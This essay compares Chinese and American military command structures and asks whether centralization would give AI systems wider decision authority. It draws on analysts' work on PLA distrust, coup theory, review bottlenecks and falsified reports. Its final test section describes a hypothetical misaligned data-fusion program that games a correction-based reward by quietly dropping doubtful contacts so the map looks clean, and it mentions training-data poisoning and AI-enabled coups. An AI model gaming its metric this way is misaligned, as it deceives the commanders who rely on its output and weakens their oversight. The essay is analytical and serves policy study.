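No single author makes the whole case that centralized command would give AI more authority in China than in the United States. Several analysts make parts of it, and the parts fit together like this:

1. Chinese leaders distrust the officers below them.
2. Integrated command systems let headquarters see and direct more units than before.
3. Headquarters cannot process that much information without AI.
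4. Few institutions in China can refuse the leadership's use of AI or expose its failures.
5. AI in Chinese command systems will therefore gain wider authority than AI in American ones.

The conclusion compares China with the United States, so the premises have to be truer of China. For example, American headquarters also have more data than their staffs can read, so information overload alone cannot explain a difference between the two countries.

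### AI as a remedy for weak officers

In the Foreign Affairs article *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul link distrust to AI most directly. They write that China's leaders do not trust the PLA's chain of command and worry that a fast-changing war would overwhelm it. The PLA "may be tempted" to use decision-support systems in place of its weak and inexperienced officers, whereas the US military requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" from well-trained people.

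The "five incapables" are good evidence of the distrust. The contrast with the United States is weaker because it compares what an American rule requires with what the PLA might be tempted to do. PLA Daily's position that a commander must make the final decision is at least as strict as the Pentagon's wording, and American officers who are short of time face temptations too.

Why leaders distrust an officer also matters. If they think a brigade commander is incompetent, they might give him a program that checks his plans and can only make recommendations within his brigade. If they think he is disloyal, they would want software that headquarters controls and that depends less on his cooperation, rather than better tools for him. Nouwens (2025) raises this second possibility in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, suggesting that if corruption persists among senior officers,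 leaders could turn to AI-enabled command to overcome potential disloyalty. But she thinks such systems are a long way off, and the obstacles she lists include political risk and a lack of trustworthy data.

Leaders who guard their control this closely may also refuse to share it with AI. Bresnick himself wrote in *China Bets Big on Military AI* that centralized decision-making may inhibit the PLA's use of decision-support systems. A theater commander who must clear every change of plan with Beijing gains little from a program that can revise the plan every ten minutes. Lim adds that PLA Daily gives almost no support to replacing commanders with AI. If the leadership wants to replace them, it is acting against the military's stated position, which Lim considers a reason to doubt that it will succeed.

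Both objections, however, are about the final decision. Xi could make every final decision himself and still let software select which reports reach him and which plans his staff compare. He probably wouldn't see this as sharing power. Distrust is therefore a better reason to expect AI to be used widely, with discretion over what people see, than to expect it to be allowed to give orders.

Analysts also disagree about how much the purges reflect Xi's distrust of his commanders. An analysis in China Leadership Monitor found that he acted mainly to improve readiness, and that factional politics and the consolidation of power explain less. If so, he may trust the new commanders more than the old ones, which would weaken the case for replacing their judgment with software. Zi Yang, in *Elite Fragmentation and Anxiety in the PLA* (2026), expects Xi to value loyalty over competence when he refills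 the CMC. If that produces loyal but mediocre generals, they would need a lot of help from software.

### What research on coups predicts

Rulers sometimes centralize command even though it makes their armies fight worse. Talmadge (2016), in *Different Threats, Different Militaries*, attributes this to fear of coups. Rulers who fear a coup promote officers for loyalty, restrict realistic training, and keep even tactical decisions at the top. They also discourage communication between units because officers could use it to organize a coup. Subordinates learn to withhold bad news. Talmadge's examples include Iraq under much of Saddam Hussein's rule and the Soviet Union from 1937 to 1941.

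The PLA only partly fits this pattern. It values loyalty and keeps major decisions at the top, but it also holds large joint exercises and has spent two decades connecting its services. A ruler afraid of his own officers would have good reason to avoid both.

Talmadge's theory can explain the mixture. She expects single-party states with strong institutions to face little risk of a coup, which leaves them free to delegate. She thinks China's victories in Korea in 1950 and against India in 1962 are consistent with this. Engelsberg Ideas' *China's century of purges* likewise argues that Xi can purge trusted lieutenants without a plausible threat of a coup. Tirk points out that the People's Armed Police has taken over much of internal security, leaving the PLA to concentrate on war.

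Coups are a greater danger in *personalist* regimes, in which neither the party nor the army can make decisions independently of the ruler. Yang's view that the purges have replaced the collective wisdom of senior officers with "the wits of one man" suggests that China has become more personalist since Talmadge's article appeared. If so, her theory predicts more centralized command, but also less realistic training and less communication between units. The large exercise around Taiwan in December 2025 and the cloud platform for the whole PLA are evidence against the last two predictions.

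AI could make it easier for a ruler to choose between safety from coups and fighting power. On a shared network, software can pass one unit's radar contacts to another while headquarters restricts what else their officers may send each other. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) similarly suggest in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that a regime that fears its military elite might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people can keep control. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* extends the idea to whole armed forces. Even dictators depend on other people's cooperation today, but machines loyal to one person could remove that limit.

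In such a force, the ruler would gain much authority but the AI might gain very little. A drone that does exactly what Xi orders has permission to act but no discretion. This is a serious objection to the argument, because AI can strengthen central control without deciding anything itself.

Orders leave gaps. "Stop every tanker" does not settle whether a freighter with fuel drums on deck counts. A ruler could answer that question for one ship but not for hundreds at once, so he would have to leave it to officers or software. If he distrusts the officers, the software's discretion grows with the number of units he tries to direct.

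### How much one headquarters can direct

Armies have layers of officers because one person can direct only a few others. The defense analyst Paul Scharre told the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours that militaries are so hierarchical mainly because human cognition is limited. If each leader can direct five people, an army needs six levels below the commander to reach 10,000 soldiers, since five to the sixth power is 15,625. If software let each leader direct 22, three levels would be enough, since 22 cubed is 10,648.

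Removing three levels would also remove the officers who made decisions there, so those decisions would have to move up to headquarters, down to the troops or into the software. Probasco and colleagues note that decision-support systems can be used to centralize command and coordinate many weapons at once, especially autonomous ones.

Centralized command would not necessarily give AI more authority than federated command, because a federation can delegate decisions in many places at once. For example, if one central PLA program made 5 percent of 10,000 routine choices a day without approval, and 20 separate American programs each made 10 percent of 500, the American programs would make 1,000 unapproved choices in total and the PLA program 500. But a fault in the PLA program could affect all 500 of its choices, while a fault in one American program could affect 50.

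On those numbers, centralization concentrates AI authority without increasing the total. The effect then depends largely on how centralized each military's software is. Maven already works across the American services, and PLA units that keep their own data limit the reach of any program in the PLA's common foundation. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul also found PLA requests that closely resembled CJADC2, so the two militaries' software designs may differ less than their command cultures.

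### Thirty officers' work for six

A headquarters that takes over decisions from its subordinates also takes over the work of checking those decisions. In a hypothetical example, an AI system produces 600 recommendations an hour, such as moving a ship, retasking a drone or adding a target to a list. A careful officer needs three minutes to check one, so checking them all would take 30 officers working continuously. If headquarters has only six, they have an average of 36 seconds for each recommendation.

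Headquarters can respond in three ways:

- **Delay.** The six officers check each recommendation properly and finish 120 an hour, while another 480 join the queue. After four hours, 1,920 are waiting, and the newest will wait 16 hours. The officers keep full control of decisions that come too late to be useful.
- **Nominal approval.** They approve or reject all 600 in 36 seconds each. On paper, a person has made every decision. In practice, the software makes most of them.
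- **Delegation.** They check the 120 most important and let the software carry out the other 480. Its discretion is now official, so someone can at least set limits on it and inspect the results.

Nominal approval is the hardest of these to detect from outside because the rules stay the same. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes in nine countries, cites earlier research to warn that time pressure and complexity can make human oversight "more formal than meaningful".

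Training may help people judge when to trust AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with members of the public of similar age and education. It tested for *automation bias* (trusting a machine too readily) and *algorithm aversion* (rejecting its advice too readily), and found some evidence that the cadets had a better sense of AI's benefits and risks. However, the cadets were American, so the finding may not apply to the PLA, and good judgment is of limited use to someone who has 36 seconds to look at a target file.

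PLA officers may also accept the software's recommendations to avoid blame. They tend to pass responsibility upward, a habit Wirth traces to the extreme concentration of power in Xi's hands, and they could pass it to software too. An officer whose decision turns out to be wrong can blame an approved program if he followed it, but has only himself to blame if he overruled it. But a wish to avoid blame could also make him ask his superior about every recommendation, which would cause delays.

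Headquarters could remedy the shortage of reviewers by delegating the review. If it passed the 600 recommendations to five subordinate headquarters with six officers each, every recommendation would get its full three minutes. A military that trusts its subordinates already has these reviewers, which is the best reason to think that centralization itself, and not just the amount of data, widens AI's discretion.

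But a decentralized military can create the same shortage by cutting staff. Maven reportedly lets a far smaller American staff do the same work, and target reviewers in the war on Iran appear to have been short of time. American commanders had a political reason to hurry and software that let them do so, though they did not generally distrust their officers.

Competition gives both militaries a reason to speed up. An essay in China-US Focus argues that each side fears falling behind and feels pressure to respond to the other's new deployments. A Foreign Affairs article on autonomous warfare maintains that the first militaries to rethink command will win future wars. American rules may not slow this much. INSS's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, an essay from the US National Defense University, judges the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons necessary but insufficient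 for current AI. Distrust and competition can each lead a military to delegate authority to AI, but no public measurement shows which has the stronger effect.

### Who can say no

American suppliers can at least refuse military demands in public. According to an opinion article in Firstpost, the Department of War designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" when the company would not remove contract terms that barred the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. It is hard to imagine a Chinese company having such a dispute with the PLA in public.

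According to Lim, PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, can discuss technical faults in AI at length but cannot blame the chairman's own campaign for any of them. That makes any fault the campaign might cause harder to debate and to train against.

The American record, though, shows that refusal and exposure may achieve little. The government punished the supplier that refused, and the department now wants contracts that permit any lawful use. Journalists and UN investigators exposed the attack on the school in Minab only after the children were dead. But the publicity preceded dozens of changes to Maven, and outsiders could compare those changes with the reported causes. If a similar mistake occurred in a Chinese program, the PLA might fix the problem just as quickly, but nobody outside would know whether it had.

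Chinese units can also resist quietly, without going through the courts or the press, as did the unit that put off joining the cloud platform and the one that regarded its storage as private property. Such resistance limits an AI program's reach, but it protects the unit's own interests, so a unit has little reason to object to a program that works well for it and badly for everyone else.

### When the reports are false

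Lim mainly argues that the purges which make AI attractive to Xi also spoil the information it needs. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have a reason to report what the leadership wants to hear. A planning program that relies on their reports repeats the exaggerations, but its output looks neutral because it comes from a machine. FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* made a similar argument in 2025, before the largest purges, warning that models trained on politically filtered intelligence could give Beijing an inflated idea of its strength in a war over Taiwan.

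The leadership knows about the false reports. In late 2025, according to Lim, the CMC issued new disciplinary rules warning units against faking combat readiness or training results. PLA Daily used the phrase "data fabrication" six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. But Lim found no article in the newspaper that connected the pressure to misreport with the quality of military AI. He suggests that PLA writers either have not seen the connection or cannot publish it.

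He makes an exception for systems that rely mainly on sensors. A program that recognizes submarines by sound does not use readiness reports, so a frightened brigade commander cannot distort its results with a false one. His argument applies mostly to planning tools that draw on readiness, supply and personnel records.

Many command systems would combine both kinds of data. A program might locate an enemy ship correctly by radar and then assign the attack to a brigade that reports 12 working launchers but has only 8. If the plan needs 10, the attack is too weak, even though every sensor worked. Lim's claim that every fabricated exercise result becomes training data is too strong, because developers can leave out doubtful records or test them against other evidence, if they are free to question a superior's report.

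False data would make AI perform worse, but it would reduce AI's authority only if people noticed and took away some of its permissions. If a program predicts success because the reports it receives are too favorable, and the leadership expects success, nobody has an obvious reason to investigate. The program could stay in use at headquarters until a war, or an exercise against an opponent free to choose its own moves, showed that the launchers did not work.

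Discovering false reports would reduce the authority of AI that relies on what officers write, but it could increase the authority of AI that checks on them. A headquarters that stops believing its brigades might install sensors on the launchers and let software judge which ones are ready. The software would then have authority it lacked when headquarters accepted the commander's word, and a faulty sensor could cause a working launcher to be left out of the plan.

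Foreign governments could also add false data. Some of the systems the PLA has requested would use news, social media and commercial satellite images, and FPRI recommends that the United States and its allies plant false indicators in such sources. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul warn that deceiving an opponent's AI in this way could cause escalation that neither side wants.

### Three tests

#### The link to the capital is cut

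If an attack cuts the Eastern Theater's connection with Beijing, its center in Nanjing can still command its ships and shorter-range missiles. But it can no longer ask the CMC for longer-range missiles or new satellite pictures, and it loses any AI service that runs only in the capital. A central AI program also loses any authority it had over the theater's forces. FPRI expects jamming and cyberattacks to leave PLA commanders without reliable AI assessments at such moments.

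A leadership that expects communications to fail can give standing authority in advance to officers, to software or to nobody. Software may make errors of interpretation, but it becomes more attractive the more a leader fears that officers will disobey. Distrust could therefore widen AI's authority most sharply in this situation. Horowitz and colleagues think that states worried about losing their ability to retaliate are the most likely to accept risky automation of nuclear forces. There is no public evidence that the PLA has given software standing authority to attack if communications fail, and doing so would contradict the official position on human decisions.

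An American task group cut off from Washington would also lose shared data, and Maven's recommendations would soon be out of date. Under mission command, the group's captains could continue to act on the commander's intent, so there is less need for software to make decisions when orders can't reach them. Drones are an exception because they have no one aboard to take over when their communications are jammed, which gives both militaries the same reason to let them continue on their own.

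#### The top operations post is vacant

Lim reported in August 2026 that China's Joint Staff Department had no chief for the first time since the Cultural Revolution. He thinks Xi could have filled the empty seats on the Central Military Commission quickly and seems willing to tolerate the vacancies. A new commission is not expected until the fall of 2027, according to NPR's *China's military promotes 2 new generals after anti-corruption purge thins ranks* (2026).

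With no chief, two theater commands that request the same satellite may wait longer for a decision. It would be tempting to have a program rank the requests. A temporary deputy might approve the program's ranking because he lacks the standing to favor one theater commander over another, and the program would then gain discretion without any change in the rules.

A vacancy can also limit the use of AI, because a deputy may not dare to authorize a new system. The Eastern Theater had no commander for most of 2025, and the exercises around Taiwan started slowly that year, which suggests that a missing superior leads to delay more than to delegation. That evidence is thin and concerns a different post.

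The closest American comparison is imperfect because the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff advises the president but does not command forces. Orders go from the president through the secretary of defense to the combatant commanders. If the senior operations officer on the Joint Staff left, a deputy would take over, and a commander in the Middle East would keep his authority and his own staff. The vacancy would create less pressure to use AI as a substitute than a similar vacancy in the PLA, although Central Command's reviewers would still be just as short of time.

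#### A faulty or misaligned component in the shared data

A *misaligned* AI pursues a goal its designers did not intend. Horowitz and colleagues warned in 2019 that AI tools can learn in ways their designers did not expect or intend, and that an enemy can "poison" their training data.

The developers of a program that merges reports about ships for every headquarters might reward it when officers make few corrections, assuming that fewer corrections mean fewer mistakes. Because officers mostly correct doubtful contacts, the program could learn to leave those contacts off the map. Corrections would then fall, and the developers would conclude that the program had improved. A faulty radar program would produce odd results that somebody might notice, but these omissions would be harder to notice because the map would look clean.

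A PLA navy headquarters that had kept its own software and records could compare its map with the shared one, so the units that slow integration by keeping their own systems would also be a safeguard. But an officer who noticed a difference would have to report that a system with high-level support was failing, and judging by Lim's argument, he might stay silent.

Separate American networks would help contain such a fault if it were in one service's software, but would help much less if it were in Maven. An analyst who doubted Maven's map could still check the original database entry, but this would help only if the entry was correct and he had time to look.

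Either military could find it hard to switch the program off, because a headquarters that has cut staff and left the sorting to software cannot quickly replace them. The decision to depend on the program may therefore be harder to reverse than an error in one record.

### The two designs compared

The evidence for the two designs is uneven. US forces have used Maven, the American system scored in the table below, in a war, while the evidence for the Chinese design comes only from prototypes, exercises, official statements and plans. In the table, "documented" means that public sources describe the feature directly, "inferred" means that it follows from the design or from how people are likely to behave, and "unknown" means that public evidence does not settle it.

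| Measure | PLA design | US design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reach | **Inferred:** very wide if units move their data to the common cloud platform, narrower while they keep their own systems | **Documented:** wide, with thousands of Maven users across several commands |
| Permission | **Unknown** for software in regular use; tests range from recommending plans to tasking drones | **Documented:** Maven reads and recommends but cannot order strikes |
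| Discretion | **Unknown:** commanders officially make the final decision, but no public record shows how closely they check the software | **Inferred:** none over firing on paper, considerable in practice when reviewers have little time |
| Reversibility | **Inferred:** lower for errors in shared data, because they could spread widely and officers may hesitate to report them | **Documented:** staff can remove a target from a list before a strike but cannot undo the strike |
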